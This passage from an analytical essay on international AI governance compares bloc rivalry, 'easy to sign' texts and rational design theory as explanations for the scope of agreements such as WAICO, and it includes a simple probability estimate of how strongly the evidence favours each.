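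Rivalry between blocs is a good explanation for which countries join which agreements. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* describes an analysis by a Chinese research institute that contrasts a Chinese path, open and focused on development, with an American one based on export controls and small exclusive groups. An American institute would describe the two paths differently, but WAICO and Pax Silica do roughly follow that division. On this view, China wants many members because a large membership makes its leadership look legitimate, and it uses a broad agenda to attract them. Rivalry explains less well why the two main rivals would set up a channel together.

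The simplest explanation is that weak texts are easy to sign. A government that promises to promote ethical AI can join without giving anything up, so there is little reason to keep any subject out. This overlaps with the theory's account of large groups, but the two differ on whether the long agenda holds together members who want different things. If it does, members should complain or leave when the organization neglects their subject, whereas if the texts are merely easy to sign, most members will hardly notice. The Business Times warns against dismissing WAICO on these grounds, because the organization does not need authority to influence how countries use AI. If its members adopt Chinese models and technical standards, a treaty with few duties could still have large effects.

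The record only weakly favours the rational design theory over the "easy to sign" explanation. Suppose the theory gives each of the seven arrangements in the table an 80 per cent chance of having the scope it has, and the "easy to sign" explanation gives each a 70 per cent chance. Someone who began with the two explanations equally likely, and counted every arrangement as a match, would end up 72 per cent confident in the theory. Even that figure is too high, because the same few governments shaped most of these arrangements, and some arrangements were partly responses to others. The seven cases may contain no more information than two independent ones, which would raise confidence from 50 to only 57 per cent. Anyone who derives predictions now also knows how the arrangements turned out, and the table omits failed or secret negotiations.

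Observers would learn more from one agreement that actually limited AI training than from several more declarations, because they could see whether the states that gave up the most received chips, trade or nothing in return.
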